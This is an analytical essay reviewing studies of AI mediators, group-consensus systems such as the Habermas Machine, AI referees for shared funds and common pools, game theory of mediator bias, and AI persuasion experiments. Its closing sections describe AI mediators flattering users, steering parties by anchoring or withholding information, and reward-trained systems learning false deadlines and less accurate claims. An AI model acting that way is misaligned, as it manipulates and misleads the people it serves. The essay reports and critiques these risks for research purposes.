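A mediator can say sensible things without bringing people closer together. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulates six negotiations from Harvard teaching materials, on subjects such as health care and environmental policy. All of them involve more than two parties, and a language model plays each party. The mediator has to notice problems and move the group towards consensus, and the main score is how much consensus rises from start to end.

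Researchers compared a basic AI mediator with a "socially intelligent" one, which looks for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication before deciding whether to speak. When the parties were competitive, consensus rose by 6.8% without a mediator, 7.0% with the basic one and 10.7% with the socially intelligent one. When the parties preferred to avoid difficult topics, it rose by 17.5% without a mediator, 14.3% with the basic one and 13.3% with the socially intelligent one. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations, so small differences may be noise, but adding a mediator didn't always help.

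A language model also graded the quality of each intervention, and the grades were almost uncorrelated (.01) with whether consensus then improved faster. Liu and colleagues give two explanations. Stubborn parties may reject even good suggestions, and good mediators sometimes have to bring a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowers consensus for a while. The second explanation is a reason not to train a mediator on consensus alone. If the farmers have been too polite to say that a draft deal would ruin them, a question that gets them to say so will reduce consensus and improve the deal.

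The result also casts doubt on *Robots in the Middle*, where people rated the messages but nobody could measure their effect. Liu and colleagues gave every simulated party a ranking of the options on each topic, so they could have checked how well the final positions served each party, but their scores measure agreement instead.

### Preparing one side at a time

Only one of these comparisons includes professional mediators, and it covers only the preparation for a negotiation. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* reports two studies in which students prepared for talks with two fictional roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. The AI was meant to ask questions that would help the students work out their priorities and consider the roommates' views, without suggesting outcomes. This makes the paper the closest to the fair-procedure aim.

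In the first study, 20 students talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.1 to 3.7 with the professionals. The AI was better at inferring what the students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

But the AI was too agreeable. In 36.6% of its messages, it affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% for the professionals. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. A student who has just heard that all of their demands are reasonable may find it harder to give any of them up. If an AI prepared the farmers and the city this way,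 both sides could be happy with their mediator but end up further from a deal.

The developers then told the AI to challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently. In a second study with 22 students, affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Students became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. With so few students, this could be chance. It could also mean that people prefer a flattering mediator to a useful one, in which case training the system on user ratings would teach it to flatter.

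The AI was also instructed not to mention that it was an AI when it introduced itself, but to admit it if asked. An AI mediator that aims for a fair procedure should disclose this without being asked, because people may want to know who or what is listening before they share private concerns.

### Evidence that a river mediator would need

Few experiments have tested an AI mediating between two people. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer, the simulations had no people in them, and the students never met their roommates. Yang and Nyarko (2026) studied pairs of people in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, but their AI proposed changes only after each pair had reached a deal. In the South Korean experiment on court mediation, people said whether the AI's proposals seemed fair, but the experiment did not check whether they were.

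Measuring how close agreements come to a standard of fairness would not be hard in a laboratory. In the jersey dispute, for example, the researchers knew everyone's points and fallbacks. If apologies are ignored and the seller has the average seller's points, the Nash solution is a full refund, with the buyer's review taken down and the seller's left up. This gives the buyer 57 points and the seller about 46. The researchers could have reported how far each agreement was from this or any other standard, and whether an AI mediator brought people closer to it.

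Many sellers would object to that solution, because it makes them pay even if the buyer did misread the listing. The points don't reflect who was right, just as the Nash solution for the river doesn't account for how the farmers got their canal. A better test would vary the facts as well as the preferences. Researchers could give one side a strong legal claim or a much better fallback, and see whether the AI's suggestions depend on the claim, the fallback or neither.

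The experiments also need a stronger human comparison. Outperforming novices who have read a page of instructions is weak evidence of how an AI would compare with mediators who have 13 years of practice. But professionals are expensive, and for many small disputes the realistic alternative to an AI is a novice or no mediator. For those disputes, the most useful comparison is between an AI and no mediator, where Hale and Gratch found no significant difference in impasses.

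These experiments also end when the talks do. They can't show whether the parties would keep an agreement, because the disputes were simulated and the seller had no real refund to pay. Researchers could check this in real disputes, and a few may soon be available to study. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* reports that Dyspute.ai, which sells an AI mediation platform to mediation providers, is just starting to get real case data from its pilots. The company hopes to reach courts and state agencies later.

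There appears to be no published field trial of an AI mediator in a water dispute, and none of the experiments here had an AI mediate a real dispute over land or fish. The closest water project is a platform described in Stanford Sustainability Accelerator's *Decentralized AI-enabled water coordination platform*, which brought together pistachio growers and groundwater agencies in California's Central Valley. The platform uses AI to help farmers adapt to scarcity, partly by giving them information about infrastructure and regulation that they often lack. It doesn't mediate between the growers and the agencies, but a mediator would need the same information to tell the growers what they stood to lose.

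## What happens when an AI seeks agreement in a group?

Most rivers and aquifers have many users, so a mediator often has to find a deal for a whole group. When there are only two parties, both must agree, but for a group, the builder of an AI mediator has to decide how many people must agree and how much weight to give those who don't.

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. The system writes statements of opinion rather than dividing resources, but it has to combine the wishes of several people, as a mediator in a river dispute would.

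### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other, as if a mediator were meeting each of them separately.

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a set of candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
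4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings into a group ranking.
5. The people rank the leading candidates themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates and repeats the process. The people rank the new statements and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The developers' follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), calls steps 2 to 4 a simulated election and gives 32 candidates as an example. One question takes about 15 minutes.

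### Better statements and slightly closer views

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The comparison covers only first drafts, because the human mediators could not revise theirs after critiques.

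The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, and people tended to like longer statements, but they still endorsed the AI's more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. So the preference for the AI's statements is not evidence that it treated the minority better.

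The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of people on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. But when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, views converged similarly, so the private drafting process may matter more than who writes the statement.

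In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Tessler and colleagues estimated from the wording that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the critiques apparently pulled the text towards the minority. But members' own views more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

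The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions. Agreement increased again. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. These sessions had no expert testimony, and the system does not check facts, so a group could agree on a mistake. In a water dispute, for example, farmers and a city could agree to share more water than their river holds.

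### Whose agreement counts most?

An earlier system from the same laboratory makes the choice of voting rule easier to see. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had a model predict how strongly each of n people would agree with a statement. They then combined the predictions u₁ to uₙ into one score:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

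The number α sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality. At α = 0, W is the average of the predictions. As α rises, the lowest predictions count for more, and in the limit only the very lowest matters. At α = 1, W is defined separately as the nth root of the product of all n predictions. This selects the same statement as the Nash solution would if everyone's fallback were zero.

Suppose four farmers and one fisher are looking for a statement about droughts, and the model predicts how much they will agree with it on a scale from 1 to 7.

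| Statement | Each farmer | Fisher | Average | Root of product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Farms get all their water before the wetland gets any | 7 | 1 | **5.8** | 4.7 | 1 |
| B. Farms and the wetland take the same percentage cut | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | **5.5** | 4 |
| C. Everyone should use water carefully | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5** |

Statement A wins under the average, B under the product and C under the worst-off rule. Choosing A means accepting that four satisfied farmers can outweigh one fisher who loses everything. The worst-off rule protects the fisher, but everyone can accept C because it leaves the dispute unresolved.

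The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of these scores. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives two reasons: scores require comparing different people's strength of feeling, and they can reward exaggeration. But rankings don't show how much each person has to lose. All four farmers rank A first, so A would beat either of the others by four votes to one. The Schulze method, one of the voting rules the essay considers suitable, always picks a statement that beats every other one head to head, so it picks A. It would do so even if the farmers liked B almost as much, although the fisher has far more to lose. The developers point out that one could change the rule to give a minority more influence.

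A rule can only pick from the statements the model wrote. If the list had contained only A and C, the fair-minded compromise, B, could not have been chosen. The essay acknowledges that the Habermas Machine did nothing to make its candidates representative beyond removing exact duplicates. The critiques help, since the fisher's objection to A might prompt the system to write B.

Bakker and colleagues compared the rules on real people and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one. Statements chosen by average rating already pleased the strongest dissenters more than those from simpler systems did, so the other rules may have had little left to improve. On about half of the questions, everyone in the group started on the same side. The choice of rule would probably matter more in a drought, when more water for the farms means less for the wetland.

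Choosing a group statement by an average can leave out what a dissenter proposed. In one example, two people were broadly happy with Britain's speed limits, and a third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The selected statement called the current limits appropriate and addressed the third person's concern about pollution only by proposing to teach drivers how speeding affects it.

The system responded to what people wrote. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions, those members rated their agreement with the result about half a point lower on the seven-point scale.

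### Critics and successors

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews three objections from 2025 to making consensus the target. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the aggregation method each build in a view of what deliberation is for, as in the drought example. With Oleart, Palomo Hernández also warns that technical fixes can take the politics out of political questions. The developers answer the first objection by saying that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it.

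*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine's good results with a survey of 1,850 Germans about how useful AI would be for various tasks in deliberation. The respondents didn't see anything an AI had written, so the survey is better evidence of first impressions than of how people would react after using such a system.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, proposes a different measure of success. In the Deliberative Reason Index, participants rate a list of considerations, such as the wetland's value as a fishery, and rank the available policies. For each pair of people, the index compares the correlation between their ratings with the correlation between their rankings:

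DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If a farmer's and a fisher's views have a correlation of −0.6 on both the considerations and the policies, the gap is zero and the index is 1, its maximum. They disagree about policy as much as they disagree about what matters. If the correlation is 0.1 on the considerations and 0.9 on the policies, the index falls to −0.6. They now want the same policies for different reasons, which a measure of consensus would count as a success.

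Flechtner applied the index to 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents argued about as politely and thoroughly as people do, but the index rose only a little, mostly on practical questions rather than ethical ones. The agents' views started out about a third as diverse as those in human assemblies and moved apart during discussion, whereas people's views usually move closer together. No humans took part, so these results don't show that the Habermas Machine fails with people. They matter more for systems in which an AI takes a person's place.

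*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that a mediator like the Habermas Machine can handle thousands of opinions, but that people don't have time to keep reading and replying. Such a system would suit a busy farmer, but if the representative gives way on a point the farmer would have fought for, the software has agreed to something the farmer has not.

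AI representatives may also agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each member's initial answer to an AI agent. In two comparisons designed to correct for differences in how people and agents took part, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. The size of the gap may not carry over to disputes over water, which, unlike logic puzzles, usually have no right answer. Even so, builders who test a mediator only on simulated groups should expect agreement to be harder to reach in real ones.

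The Habermas Machine's developers also suggest a way to handle large groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would seek a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. People could check the statements at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary of a thousand opinions. But the result could depend on who sits where. If 100 of the residents fish for a living and one sits at each table, they could be outvoted at every table and their views left out of the statements that reach the second stage. If they instead filled ten tables of their own, they would reach that stage with ten statements.

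### An AI that divides money

People give up nothing when they agree on a statement, so experiments with money are closer to a dispute over water. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to divide a shared fund in whatever way would win the most votes. The game has four players. One receives 10 coins each round, and the other three receive an equal number each, between 2 and 10. The players decide how many of their coins to put into the fund, which grows by 60% before a referee divides it among them.

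Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others contribute all of their 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three traditional schemes would divide it as follows:

| Scheme | How it pays | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

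Each scheme has a drawback. Equal payments reward people who contribute nothing, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian scheme preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian scheme returns half of the richer player's contribution, and in the experiment richer players did not increase their contributions as poorer ones did.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, including how they voted, and then trained the AI referee by trial and error to win those simulated votes. Next, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's scheme and ten under a rival, and voted on which to play again. The AI's scheme won 66.2% of the votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against libertarianism and 54.5% against liberal egalitarianism. When inequality was greatest, its share against liberal egalitarianism was 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie.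 The published version, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, reports that the AI also won 62.4% of the votes against trained human referees, who earned £2 for each vote they won.

The winning scheme was close to liberal egalitarianism and helped players who started with less, but it returned almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half of their coins.

### An AI that manages a common pool

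In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a game more like a fishery. A pool starts with 200 units, its maximum. Each round, a manager allocates units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, so the pool stays full if the players return five sevenths of what they receive. If the pool empties, the game ends for everyone.

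Equal allocation usually led the pool to collapse, because players could keep everything and still receive a share. When the manager instead allocated units in proportion to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing even once received no more units. The pool lasted all 40 rounds in 60% of those games, but never with all four players still taking part.

The researchers trained an AI manager to maximise the players' total earnings. With real players, it produced about 150% higher earnings than the proportional rule and shared them more equally. The pool lasted to the end in 65% of its games, and in 55% of those all four players were still active. The AI was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a good offer.

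Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule to imitate this. If the pool holds R units, the rule divides a fraction (R/200)²² of the pool equally and allocates the rest in proportion to what people last returned. It shares about a third of the pool equally when there are 190 units, but almost nothing equally when there are 150. In a later test, a retrained AI earned the players more in total than the simple rule did, but the simple rule spread the earnings more evenly. The players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played with it again.

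This preference is hard to interpret because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players only that the AI aimed to make them all as much money as possible. People may have preferred the rule, the more equal results or the explanation. If they preferred the explanation, a water agency might do well to use AI to find a good policy and then write it as a rule that farmers can check. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the harder case of many connected local pools, which is closer to a basin with many wells.

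### Is winning a vote acceptance, fairness or neither?

Neither of these AIs was a mediator. The players could withhold their coins, but they couldn't refuse the division, and in the common-pool game they had no vote. In the investment game, each scheme's chance of being played again equalled its share of the votes, so a player could end up playing under a scheme they had voted against. The acceptance aim requires every party to agree, so a majority vote doesn't satisfy it.

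Winning a vote doesn't make an outcome fair either, since people can vote for whatever benefits them most. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" but consider it less acute in their game, where the disadvantaged always outnumber the advantaged. In a dispute over a river, the disadvantaged can easily be the minority, and if every resident has a vote, a large city can always outvote a fishing village.

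Another result from the investment game shows that a minority can be safe from the majority when the group depends on its contributions. The researchers trained a second AI referee with simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this referee paid most of the fund to the three poorer ones. That should have won three of the four votes, but the richer player stopped contributing and everyone had less to share. Overall, 57.2% of players preferred the original scheme. A fishing village that adds no water to the river lacks this protection because it has no comparable contribution to withhold.

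Voting can still be part of a fair procedure if the parties agree beforehand to be bound by the result, settle who has a vote, and exclude some things, such as drinking water, from the vote. Koster and colleagues similarly propose adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective.

In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) simulate a group that wants to write a text together. Each member starts as a coalition of one, with their own ideal version of the text. An AI mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise between their texts that is closer to the larger coalition's. In the basic model, members join a coalition behind the proposal if they prefer it to the status quo, and the process stops once one coalition contains a majority of the group.

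In simulations with sentences about global warming, the best mediator generated ten possible compromises and chose the one nearest the target. It needed an average of 4.8 rounds to build a majority, compared with 7.5 for a mediator that wrote only one suggestion and 41.8 for one that proposed random sentences. No people took part, and the researchers assumed that the simulated members always prefer a sentence closer in meaning to their own, so the results don't show whether real people would like the text.

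The stopping rule can also leave people out needlessly. In an example from Briman and colleagues, B and C accept a compromise, and because they are two of the three members, the process ends before the mediator asks A. But the distances in the example imply that the compromise is at most 4 units from A's ideal, while the status quo is 9 away, so A would have accepted it too, making the agreement unanimous. A builder can set the model to require consensus instead, but a single member could then block any deal.

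### Endorsing a text and giving up water

Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI mediation could help with contract negotiations and conflict resolution, but their participants gave up nothing when they endorsed a statement. Someone could agree that Britain should take in more asylum seekers without having to house one. The farmers might likewise endorse a statement that the wetland is important and then refuse to release water for it.

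The Habermas Machine can also accommodate a minority by lengthening the text, for example by adding a sentence about the fisher's concerns without deleting the farmers' paragraph. But if the river holds 100 units of water and the wetland gets 15, the farmers and the city have only 85 to share. Vague wording can hide this conflict. The farmers and the city might both endorse "a reasonable share for the city in dry years" when the farmers mean 20 units and the city means 50.

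People who write an opinion for a study also have little reason to misrepresent it, unlike a city bargaining over its water. Koster's players did have money at stake, but they could earn at most £8 each in the investment game. The researchers supplied that money, so no player risked a livelihood.

The Habermas Machine's cycle of private drafts and critiques could still help parties write a water agreement if the drafts contain numbers. People can criticise and revise "When the river holds 70 units, the farmers take 45 and the city takes 25" like any other statement. Each party would then have to sign the agreement, because a model's prediction that the farmers would rank it first doesn't commit them to releasing the city's 25 units.

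## Can an AI mediator steer the parties to the deal it prefers?

Whoever drafts a water agreement chooses the numbers in the first draft. In the river dispute, the farmers' canal lets them take 40 units without a deal, and the city can take 10, so both sides gain from any split that gives the farmers between 40 and 90 units. Every split in that range uses all the water, so efficiency doesn't favor one over another. A mediator that aims only for acceptance does equally well by that standard whether the farmers get 45 units or 85, so it is free to choose within a 50-unit range. The parties' own bargaining limits that choice somewhat, but the mediator influences the bargaining too.

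### Steering without lying

A mediator can change the result without saying anything false, through what psychologists call anchoring. If it opens by suggesting 80 units for the farmers, the two sides will probably haggle over how far to come down from 80, but if it opens with 50, they will probably haggle over how far to go up.

Private talks give the mediator more ways to steer the parties. Suppose the farmers privately admit that they could live with 55 units. The mediator can tell the city that the farmers have some flexibility, or it can say nothing. It also chooses how to describe each side's fallback. If the farmers would rely on a canal that could silt up and the city on a reservoir that could run low, a mediator that mentions only the canal's risk will make only the farmers more willing to compromise.

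A mediator can also influence the deal by choosing when to push for agreement. Suppose the farmers have come down from 85 units to 75, while the city has only raised its offer from 45 to 50. If the mediator splits the difference now, the farmers get 62.5. If it waits a month while the city's tanks run down, the city may offer 65, and splitting the difference would then give the farmers 70.

An AI can do several of these things in a single message. In the jersey disputes, Hale and Gratch found that the AI mediator's messages served an average of 3.1 functions each, compared with 1.1 for the novices' messages. A farmer who is pleased that the first sentence of a message describes his problem correctly may not notice that the last sentence proposes a number.

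Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that mediators should deliberately steer participants to better outcomes through payments, recommendations and control over who learns what. Their subject is companies choosing which AI agents to deploy, not people in a dispute. In one of their examples, two companies would both earn more if they used stronger models and one of them gave up a pricing tool. Neither has a reason to change alone, so a mediator that gets them to change together helps both.

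No such improvement exists between 40 and 90 units, because every extra unit for the farmers is one less for the city. Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly measure welfare by the sum of everyone's utilities, although they allow for other goals. In the river dispute, a mediator that maximized this sum would give the farmers only the 40 units they could take anyway, and the city the entire benefit of the deal.

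### Why the parties might not believe it

A mediator can steer the parties only if they believe what it says, and parties who know which deal it prefers can discount its claims accordingly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows a figure that a decision-maker needs but wants a different decision than the decision-maker does. They proved that such an adviser can credibly report only which range the figure falls in, not its exact value. Under some further assumptions, the reports become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer.

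Suppose the mediator knows how much the farmers' canal can carry, while the city knows only that it is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 units. The city wants to offer the farmers exactly what the canal can carry, and the mediator wants the offer to be 10 units higher, to be safe. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual offer and the offer it prefers. If the city took the mediator's figure at face value, the mediator would always add 10, so the city can't trust the figure.

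The mediator can still credibly say whether the canal carries more or less than 30 units. The city then offers the middle of the range it is told, either 15 or 65. If the true figure is below 30, the mediator prefers the offer of 15, and if it is above 30, the mediator prefers 65. At exactly 30, the mediator would like an offer of 40, which is equally far from both. It therefore gains nothing by lying. If the mediator wanted only 1 unit more than the city did, it could credibly distinguish as many as seven ranges. If it wanted 25 more, nothing it said would be credible.

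*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002) applies similar reasoning to international mediators, and its result poses a problem for mediators who aim for acceptance. Suppose the city thinks the canal is equally likely to carry 40 units or 70, and can make one final offer. If it offers slightly more than 70, the farmers will sign and the city keeps almost 30. If it offers slightly more than 40, it keeps almost 60 when the canal carries 40, but when the canal carries 70 the farmers refuse and the city gets only its fallback of 10. The low offer is worth about 35 units on average, so the city makes it, and half the time there is no deal.

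A mediator now joins the talks with an engineer's report on the canal that is right 80% of the time. If the mediator passed on the report honestly, the city would match its offer to the report, and the talks would fail only 10% of the time. But a mediator that only wants a deal has a reason to say 70 regardless of the report, because the farmers never refuse the higher offer. The city knows this, so it ignores the mediator and gambles as before, and the talks fail five times as often as they would with an honest mediator.

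A mediator that also wants the city to have more water can do better. When the figure in the report is 40, telling the truth gets the city 20 more units on average, at a 20% risk of no deal. If the mediator thinks the risk is worth taking, it will tell the truth in that case, so the city can believe it when it says the canal is large. But the bias can't be too strong. In Kydd's model, nobody can believe a mediator that would push its favoured side to demand more than that side would want to.

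Kydd illustrates this with two wars. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, told Argentina's generals that Britain would fight for the Falklands. They didn't believe Haig, who admitted that he sympathised with Britain. In 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, the envoy of a Russia known to favour Serbia, persuaded Slobodan Milošević to accept a deal over Kosovo. The contrast fits the theory, but NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months, and that may have influenced Milošević more than Chernomyrdin did.

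In this model, an honest mediator can make the talks fail more often. Suppose the city already thinks there is a 70% chance that the canal is large. Without a mediator, it would make the safe offer of 70, and the talks would always succeed. An honest mediator will sometimes report that the canal is small, the city will then make the low offer, and the talks will fail 14% of the time. A developer who judges the mediator by the number of agreements signed would conclude that it did harm, although its advice gets the city more water on average.

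All of this assumes that the parties reason like game theorists. A city's professional negotiators may come close, but farmers who have never been through a mediation are more likely to believe a friendly, well-informed system. A mediator that neither side has reason to believe could therefore steer the farmers but not the city.

### What private talks can add

Kydd's mediator has its own source of information. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, asked what happens if a mediator knows only what the parties tell it. If farmers with a small canal expect the city to lower its offer if they admit it, they will say the canal is large. If their answer can't affect the offer, they have no reason to lie, but the answer is useless. Fey and Ramsay proved that no mediator or set of rules can solve this problem in their model, however often the mediator goes back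 and forth.

They also reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only passed information between the parties, and had no source of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. As a contrast, they describe Robert Gates's visit to India and Pakistan during the 1990 crisis. He brought American intelligence and war game results, which indicated that neither country would benefit from a war.

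The proof covers disputes over a single divisible thing, in which each side is unsure how much the other would lose by fighting. It doesn't rule out a mediator discovering that both sides want the reservoir's main release in June. But it suggests that an AI mediator can't find out how far the farmers would really go just by interviewing them more patiently.

Private talks can help if what one side knows also affects what the other would get without a deal. Suppose two farming districts dispute 100 units of water and will go to court if they don't agree. Each district's evidence is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the district knows which. A trial wastes 30 units. If their evidence is equally good, each district would get 35 of the remaining 70. Otherwise, the district with strong evidence would get all 70.

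Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, worked out the best a mediator can do in disputes like this. It asks each side in private how strong its case is and then follows a rule that both sides know:

| What the districts report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70 for the strong one and 30 for the weak one five times in eight, and otherwise 50 each |
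| Both strong | Proposes 50 each half the time, and otherwise quits |

A weak district that tells the truth gets 43.75 units on average. If it claims to be strong, it sometimes gets 70 but risks meeting a strong opponent in court after the mediator quits. It still averages 43.75, so it gains nothing by lying. A strong district that receives a proposal of 50 doesn't know whether its opponent is weak or strong. The chance that the opponent is weak is 3 in 7, so going to court would also get the district 50 units on average, and it has no reason to refuse. The districts reach a deal seven times in eight. Hörner and colleagues proved that an arbitrator who could enforce the settlement would do no better.

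This mediator steers the parties by withholding information. A strong district that settles for 50 would have gone to court if it had known its opponent was weak. But the district agreed to the rule beforehand, and the mediator told it nothing false.

The method works only if the talks are confidential, the mediator is unbiased, and the mediator will actually quit. If it never quit, weak districts would all claim to be strong. An AI mediator rewarded only for signed deals would learn to keep making proposals, and would lose the threat of quitting that keeps the parties honest. A developer could instead build the rule for quitting into the software and publish it, which is a firmer commitment than most human mediators could make.

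Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested this in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020) with 144 people and a computer that followed the rule in the table. People with a weak position admitted it to the computer 57% of the time, compared with 31% when they wrote directly to their opponent. But they reached no more deals with the computer than without it. The method depends on strong districts accepting 50, which they are only just willing to do. If even a few weak districts lie, an opponent who claims to be strong may be weak, and a strong district does better by refusing.

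People are more candid with a confidential mediator, as the theory predicts, but this leads to less agreement than it predicts. The rule was the best one for perfectly rational people, but a cruder rule that gives everyone a clear reason to accept might have worked better with real people.

### Should a mediator take sides?

*Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023) reviews two models whose results contradict Kydd's on bias. In Rauchhaus's model, which is very similar to Kydd's, impartial mediators do better than biased ones. In Smith and Stam's, biased mediators don't work at all. The disagreement is partly over definitions. Kydd calls a mediator biased if it shares one side's preferences, while Rauchhaus calls it biased if it wants something more extreme than either side does.

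The evidence from real wars is also mixed. Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, analysed 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004 and found that those reached through biased mediation were more likely to include power sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions for justice. He argued that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end, so they hurry the parties into lower-quality agreements. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argued instead that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take it on. If he is right, comparisons between mediators partly reflect which mediators take on which wars.

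Mediators in wars are often governments with money and armies, so these findings may not carry over to AI mediators. Svensson's argument about motives carries over more easily, because it applies to any mediator that aims for an agreement regardless of its terms. An AI that aims for whatever agreement the parties will accept fits that description better than a diplomat does.

### How well do language models persuade people?

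*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to argue for a particular view. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with that view from 0 to 100 before and after. People who talked to one of the leading models of early 2025 moved about 9 to 12 points further towards the view it argued for than people who had no such conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed about two fifths of the original effect.

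The most effective of eight strategies was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. Personal details mattered more in a smaller experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, also published in 2025, in which people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those details, it did about as well as a person.

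Hackenburg and colleagues also checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a serious problem for a mediator, because much of its job is supplying facts, and the farmers may have no engineer to check them.

These results don't measure how many units of water an AI could persuade someone to give up. People lose nothing by changing an answer about politics, but a farmer who gives up 10 units loses part of a crop. He will also hear the city's side, and perhaps his neighbours', before he signs. In the jersey disputes, where people had a little money at stake, the AI mediator calmed sellers but did not significantly reduce impasses.

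Other differences make a mediator more persuasive. The system in the political experiments openly argued for one side, and farmers may be less wary of one that presents itself as neutral. The mediator also knows things about the other side that the farmers don't, and its influence has to last only until they sign. If most of the effect wears off within a month, as it did for political opinions, the farmers may regret the deal by the time they open the sluices.

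### What a reward for signatures teaches

An AI mediator can learn to manipulate people without being taught how. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the main model wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The researchers didn't tell the system which tactics to prefer, so it picked whatever had worked. The method raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points, from 7.3, but added only 0.6 points on average for commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

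A builder could do the same with a model that predicts whether the parties will sign. Sometimes the highest-scoring reply would be a clear explanation of why the deal is good for both sides. At other times it would be a false deadline or an exaggerated account of the risks of refusing, and the reward doesn't favor the honest reply. A small budget wouldn't do much to prevent this. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as huge proprietary ones with this kind of training.

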